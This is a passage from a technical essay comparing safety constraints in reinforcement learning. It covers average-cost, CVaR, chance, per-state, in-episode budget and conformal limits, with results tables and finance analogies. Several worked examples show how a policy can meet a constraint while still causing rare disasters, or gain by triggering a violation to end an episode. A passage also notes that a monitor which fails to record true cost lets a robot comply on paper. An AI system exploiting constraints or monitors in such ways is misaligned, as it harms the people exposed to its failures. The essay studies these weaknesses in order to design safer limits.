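| EcoAnt | Indicator (CPO) | 3.0% | 0% | 203 |
| EcoAnt | CVaR (CVaR-CPO) | 3.8% | 0% | 123 |
| EcoAnt | Canary | 0.2% | 100% | 81 |
| PointGoal | No constraint (PPO) | 51.2% | 0% | 69.0 |
| PointGoal | Indicator (CPO) | 6.0% | 0% | 12.1 |
| PointGoal | CVaR (CVaR-CPO) | 1.5% | 87% | 6.4 |
| PointGoal | Canary | 1.1% | 87% | 4.0 |
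| IcyLake | No constraint (PPO) | 30.8% | 0% | 1.00 |
| IcyLake | Indicator (CPO) | 4.1% | 7% | 0.96 |
| IcyLake | CVaR (CVaR-CPO) | 2.0% | 53% | 0.93 |
| IcyLake | Canary | 1.6% | 87% | 0.67 |

Canary was the most consistent across the three tasks, but the CVaR method did equally well on PointGoal, possibly with a higher return. Canary's safety also came with a much lower return, 94% below that of the unconstrained policy on both EcoAnt and PointGoal.

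None of the runs on those two tasks satisfied the Cantelli condition on average. Mean cost was typically 6.1 standard deviations below the limit on EcoAnt and 5.0 on PointGoal, instead of the required 7. At those distances, the inequality guarantees only that at most 2.6% and 3.8% of episodes exceed the limit. The lower measured rates are good evidence about these policies, but the inequality doesn't guarantee them. The missed condition may also help explain the low returns, because the method takes a step that reduces the violation and ignores reward when no nearby policy satisfies the constraint.

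A Gaussian distribution with the same means and standard deviations would predict violation rates about two million times too low on EcoAnt and 30,000 times too low on PointGoal.

### Limits on the average severity of the tail

A CVaR limit controls severity as well as frequency. If the average cost over the worst fraction α of episodes must stay within a budget d, then at most a fraction α/k of episodes can have a cost of k times the budget, compared with 1/k under an average constraint. But the limit still averages within the tail, so a policy can meet it despite a few disastrous episodes if many others in the tail are harmless.

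Armstrong and Brigo (2017), in *Optimizing S-shaped utility and implications for risk management*, show that a limit on expected shortfall, another name for CVaR, can fail completely in a financial market. They study investors who care little about how large an extreme loss is, such as a trader with limited liability, who may lose a job but does not have to repay the bank. The highest expected utility such an investor can achieve is the same with or without the limit.

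The proof uses a trade that pays a modest gain almost always and causes an enormous loss very rarely. Suppose the worst 10% of outcomes may average a loss of no more than 10. Both of these constructed trades comply:

| Trade | Result in 99.9% of cases | Result in 0.1% of cases | Average of the worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | +100 | −10,900 | −10 |
| Large | +1,000 | −100,000 | −10 |

The worst tenth of outcomes includes 99 wins for every disaster, and their gains offset most of the loss. The trader can make the trade as large as they like without changing the average.

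The trader must also be able to afford the trade, which depends on assumptions about the market. By accepting the loss, the trader in effect sells other people insurance against a rare outcome. If the state price there is 10, meaning buyers pay ten times the outcome's probability for protection, either trade brings in a net payment of 10 at the start. Armstrong and Brigo assume that the investor can buy or sell any payoff at a fixed price, that losses can be unlimited, and that state prices rise without limit in ever rarer outcomes. The Black–Scholes model, the standard model of option prices, satisfies the condition on state prices whenever the stock's expected return differs from the interest rate.

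Most of this doesn't apply to a trained policy. Robot costs are never negative, so harmless episodes in the tail count as zero and can't offset a disaster. An episode's cost also has a maximum, and the robot receives no upfront payment for accepting rare accidents. A CVaR limit therefore does restrict the robot. It offers less protection when costs can be negative, as in some language model training. If 1% of responses cost 90 and the rest cost −10, the worst 10% average zero, which meets a limit of zero. Replacing negative costs with zero, as RePO does, would raise that average to 9.

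Chen, Stadje and Zhang (2020), in *On the equivalence between Value-at-Risk and Expected Shortfall in non-concave optimization*, study a closer parallel, a financial firm that maximises the surplus left after paying its debts and whose wealth cannot fall below zero. VaR and expected-shortfall limits both reduce the firm's probability of default when they are strict enough to bind. But both lead to the same investment strategy, which leaves nothing for creditors when the firm does default, so the expected-shortfall limit makes defaults rarer but no less severe. A robot that gains reward from speeding could similarly drive at full speed throughout one episode in 400.

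Armstrong and Brigo instead propose limiting the average of the loss raised to a power γ greater than 1. With γ = 2, the small trade above has an average squared loss of about 119,000 and the large one 10 million, so a fixed limit eventually stops the trader from enlarging the trade. They prove that such a limit restrains an investor with limited liability if the average of the state price raised to the power γ/(γ − 1) is finite and the investor cannot reach maximum utility with limited money. The first condition holds in the Black–Scholes model for every γ above 1.

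The equivalent for a policy is a limit on the mean squared cost, 𝔼[C²]. If the limit is 625, a policy that costs 25 in every episode just complies, while at most one episode in 1,600 can cost 1,000. Tangri and Calliess need the same quantity to calculate the variance, and they show how to split it into steps. If y_t is the cost accumulated before step t, then without discounting

$$C^2 = \sum_t \left(c_t^2 + 2\,y_t\,c_t\right).$$

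When each violation costs 1, the first adds 1 to C², the 26th adds 51, and the 1,000th adds 1,999. The policy must observe y_t to account for this increase. A limit on 𝔼[C²] is still a limit on an expectation, so a policy can satisfy it and still cause disasters if they are rare enough.

### Results from training with CVaR limits

Errors in the cost critic weaken both kinds of constraint, but the bound on the true CVaR stays much lower under a CVaR limit. Keswani and colleagues prove that if the predicted CVaR is at most d and the predicted quantiles have a root-mean-square error of δ, the true CVaR is at most d + δ/√α. With d = 25, δ = 5 and α = 0.1, this bound is 40.8, compared with 300 when the limit is on the predicted mean.

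They report the lowest cost in seven of ten simulated tasks, with reductions of 19% to 63% in the speed-limited ones. On the Ant task, their method earned a return of 3,104 at an average cost of 3.6, while a CVaR method that assumes Gaussian costs earned 2,846 at an average cost of 10.6. But a mean cost of 3.6 is consistent with a CVaR of up to 36 at α = 0.1, so it doesn't confirm that the worst tenth of episodes stayed within 25.

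Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, apply CVaR to the cost of individual steps instead of whole episodes. They compared their method with an unconstrained policy on four navigation tasks:

| Task | Cost, unconstrained | Cost, with limit | Return, unconstrained | Return, with limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
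| Button | 150.8 | 0.0 | 24.3 | 2.6 |
| Circle | 206.7 | 0.0 | 60.2 | 39.2 |
| Goal | 45.1 | 0.0 | 21.9 | 13.6 |
| Push | 38.5 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 2.4 |

The result on the Goal task is encouraging, because Tetteh and Fleming's stricter methods lost nearly all their return on what appears to be the same task before they controlled the tail. But each figure is the mean of only ten episodes, so even a mean cost of zero is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a policy that incurs cost in up to 26% of episodes. The method also requires long training and careful tuning.

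In these navigation tasks, where a step costs either 0 or 1, the CVaR of the step cost also can't distinguish violations spread across episodes from violations concentrated in a few. If a share v of all steps are violations, the CVaR is v/α, up to a maximum of 1, so a limit on it is just a tighter limit on the mean. A policy with 25 violations in every episode gets the same score as one with 1,000 violations in one episode out of 40 and none in the rest. On speed-limited tasks, where Lee and colleagues apply the limit to speed itself, the measure does reflect how far the robot exceeds the threshold.

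### Limits that apply during the episode

A policy that can observe its remaining budget can become more careful after using much of it early. Sauté RL, a 2022 method, gives the policy this information to keep every episode within budget. Tangri and Calliess cite it as a precedent for their own use of accumulated cost. Sauté RL replaces the reward with a penalty once the budget is gone, as in the budget-as-state runs that Tetteh and Fleming examined.

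Because a penalty is finite, a large enough gain can still justify exceeding the budget. If the penalty is a fixed amount for each remaining step, further violations add no penalty once the policy runs out of budget. The policy may then violate the limit on every remaining step, just as a chance constraint allows.

Ending all future reward at the first violation deters violations less as the episode goes on, because the robot has less reward left to lose. Suppose a robot earns 0.02 per step for 1,000 steps, and a shortcut earns an extra 0.5 but has a 10% chance of a violation. At step 100, a violation would forfeit 18 units of reward, so the expected loss is 1.8 and the robot avoids the shortcut. After step 750, the expected loss is below 0.5 and the robot takes it. If the remaining steps would bring negative reward, as in tasks that penalise delay, the robot may gain by causing a violation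 to end the episode. The rule also makes no distinction between scraping a shelf and injuring a worker.

A per-state limit requires the expected cost of the policy's next action to be no more than a threshold κ in each state s:

$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,c(s,a) \;\le\; \kappa \quad \text{for every } s .$$

Safe behaviour in one state can't offset a violation in another, because the costs of different states never enter the same sum. In the three-state example, κ = 1 allows the policy to take the risk in half of common episodes, a tenth of occasional ones and a hundredth of the rarest. Its mean cost is exactly 1, the same as the earlier budget, so the results are directly comparable:

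| Constraint | Mean gain | Mean cost | CVaR at α = 0.1 | CVaR at α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost of at most 1 | 1.00 | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Expected cost of at most 1 in every state | 0.51 | 1 | 2.8 | 10.2 |

The per-state limit sharply reduces the tail cost but also removes about half of the gain. It still allows a policy that incurs a cost of 100 in one episode out of 10,000, because it averages over the policy's random choices within each state. Limiting the cost of every action the policy might take would prevent this.

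Armstrong, Brigo and Tse (2020), in *The Importance of Dynamic Risk Constraints for Limited Liability Operators*, study a risk manager who checks a trader's exposure continuously instead of only at the end. At each moment, the manager estimates the loss over a short period, assuming the trader's holdings stay fixed. If the limit is strict enough relative to the asset's expected return, it caps the position's size, even for a trader with limited liability. For example, a one-day VaR limit of 100 at the 1% level would let a trader hold about 3,400 worth of a stock with an annual volatility of 20%, ignoring its expected return. But Armstrong and colleagues argue that a CVaR limit may fail again if the trader can also buy and sell derivatives, because the trader can keep replacing one trade that risks a rare disaster with another, each of which passes the check.

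All these rules depend on the state representation. A budget counter works only if the monitor records the true cost, which the camera-based monitor in the warehouse passage does not. Aliasing also turns a per-state limit back into an average constraint. The limit applies to the representation, and all the passage's hidden states share one representation, so the robot complies if their average cost is below κ.

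### Calibrating a finished policy

Conformal risk control is a statistical method for adjusting a finished system, for example by setting a robot's maximum speed. Its guarantee may sound stricter than an average constraint, but in its basic form it also concerns an expected loss. The designer runs n calibration episodes at each candidate setting and chooses the least cautious one for which

$$\frac{n\,\bar{C} + B}{n+1} \;\le\; d ,$$

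where C̄ is the mean cost in the calibration episodes and B is the highest possible cost of an episode. If cost never rises as the setting becomes more cautious, the expected cost of the next episode is at most d.

With 1,000 calibration episodes, B = 1,000 and d = 25, the measured mean cost must be no more than 24.0. A setting at which 24 of the 1,000 episodes cost 1,000 each and the others cost nothing would pass. The method protects against errors in estimating the mean, but not against cost being concentrated in a few episodes. Applying the method to an indicator of whether an episode exceeds the budget would instead guarantee a chance constraint, which has the weaknesses described above.

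The guarantee also requires the next episode to come from the same distribution as the calibration episodes. Retraining the policy after calibration, or using it where dangerous states are more common, would break that assumption. Even without such changes, the guarantee averages over possible calibration samples, so an unlucky sample can produce a setting whose true mean cost is above d.

### When an average constraint is still the better choice

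Stricter limits reduce reward, but the amount varies widely. OQ-SAC lost about a tenth of its return by controlling the tail on HalfCheetah, while Canary earned 94% less than an unconstrained policy on PointGoal. These figures include reward lost to flaws in the training method as well as to the limits themselves, so better training could reduce some of the losses.

A stricter limit can also be impossible to meet. Suppose chance alone gives every policy a Gaussian cost with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 6. Only 0.6% of episodes exceed a budget of 25, so every policy easily meets a chance constraint at the 2% level. The Cantelli condition at the same level requires the mean plus seven standard deviations to be at most 25. Here that sum is 52, so no policy can meet the condition. Zero-tolerance limits on individual states are also impossible to meet whenever noise is unbounded or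 an episode can start in a state with no safe action.

Stricter limits are not worth these drawbacks when an operator can pool the costs, as with the rovers that share spare wheels. Suppose a delivery company's robots behave like the 90/10 policy, and each unit of cost is a little tyre wear. Over 1,000 independent runs, the total cost averages 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 950, so the company can budget for it. A CVaR limit of 25 at α = 0.1 would allow only a quarter as many high-wear runs. The company would lose most of the reward from those runs to reduce variation that hardly affects it.

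Pooling works only if individual harms are small and the runs don't all go wrong together. If a wet day affects all 1,000 runs at once, the total harm is 100,000 on one day in ten and zero on the others, with the same mean as before. Whoever bears the harm from the bad runs must also benefit from the good ones. A worker injured by a robot gains nothing from its safe trips past other people.

Many systems have both kinds of cost, and designers can limit them separately, with an average constraint on wear and energy and a per-state limit on danger to people. Under a single combined budget, a policy could offset a higher risk of injury by using less electricity.
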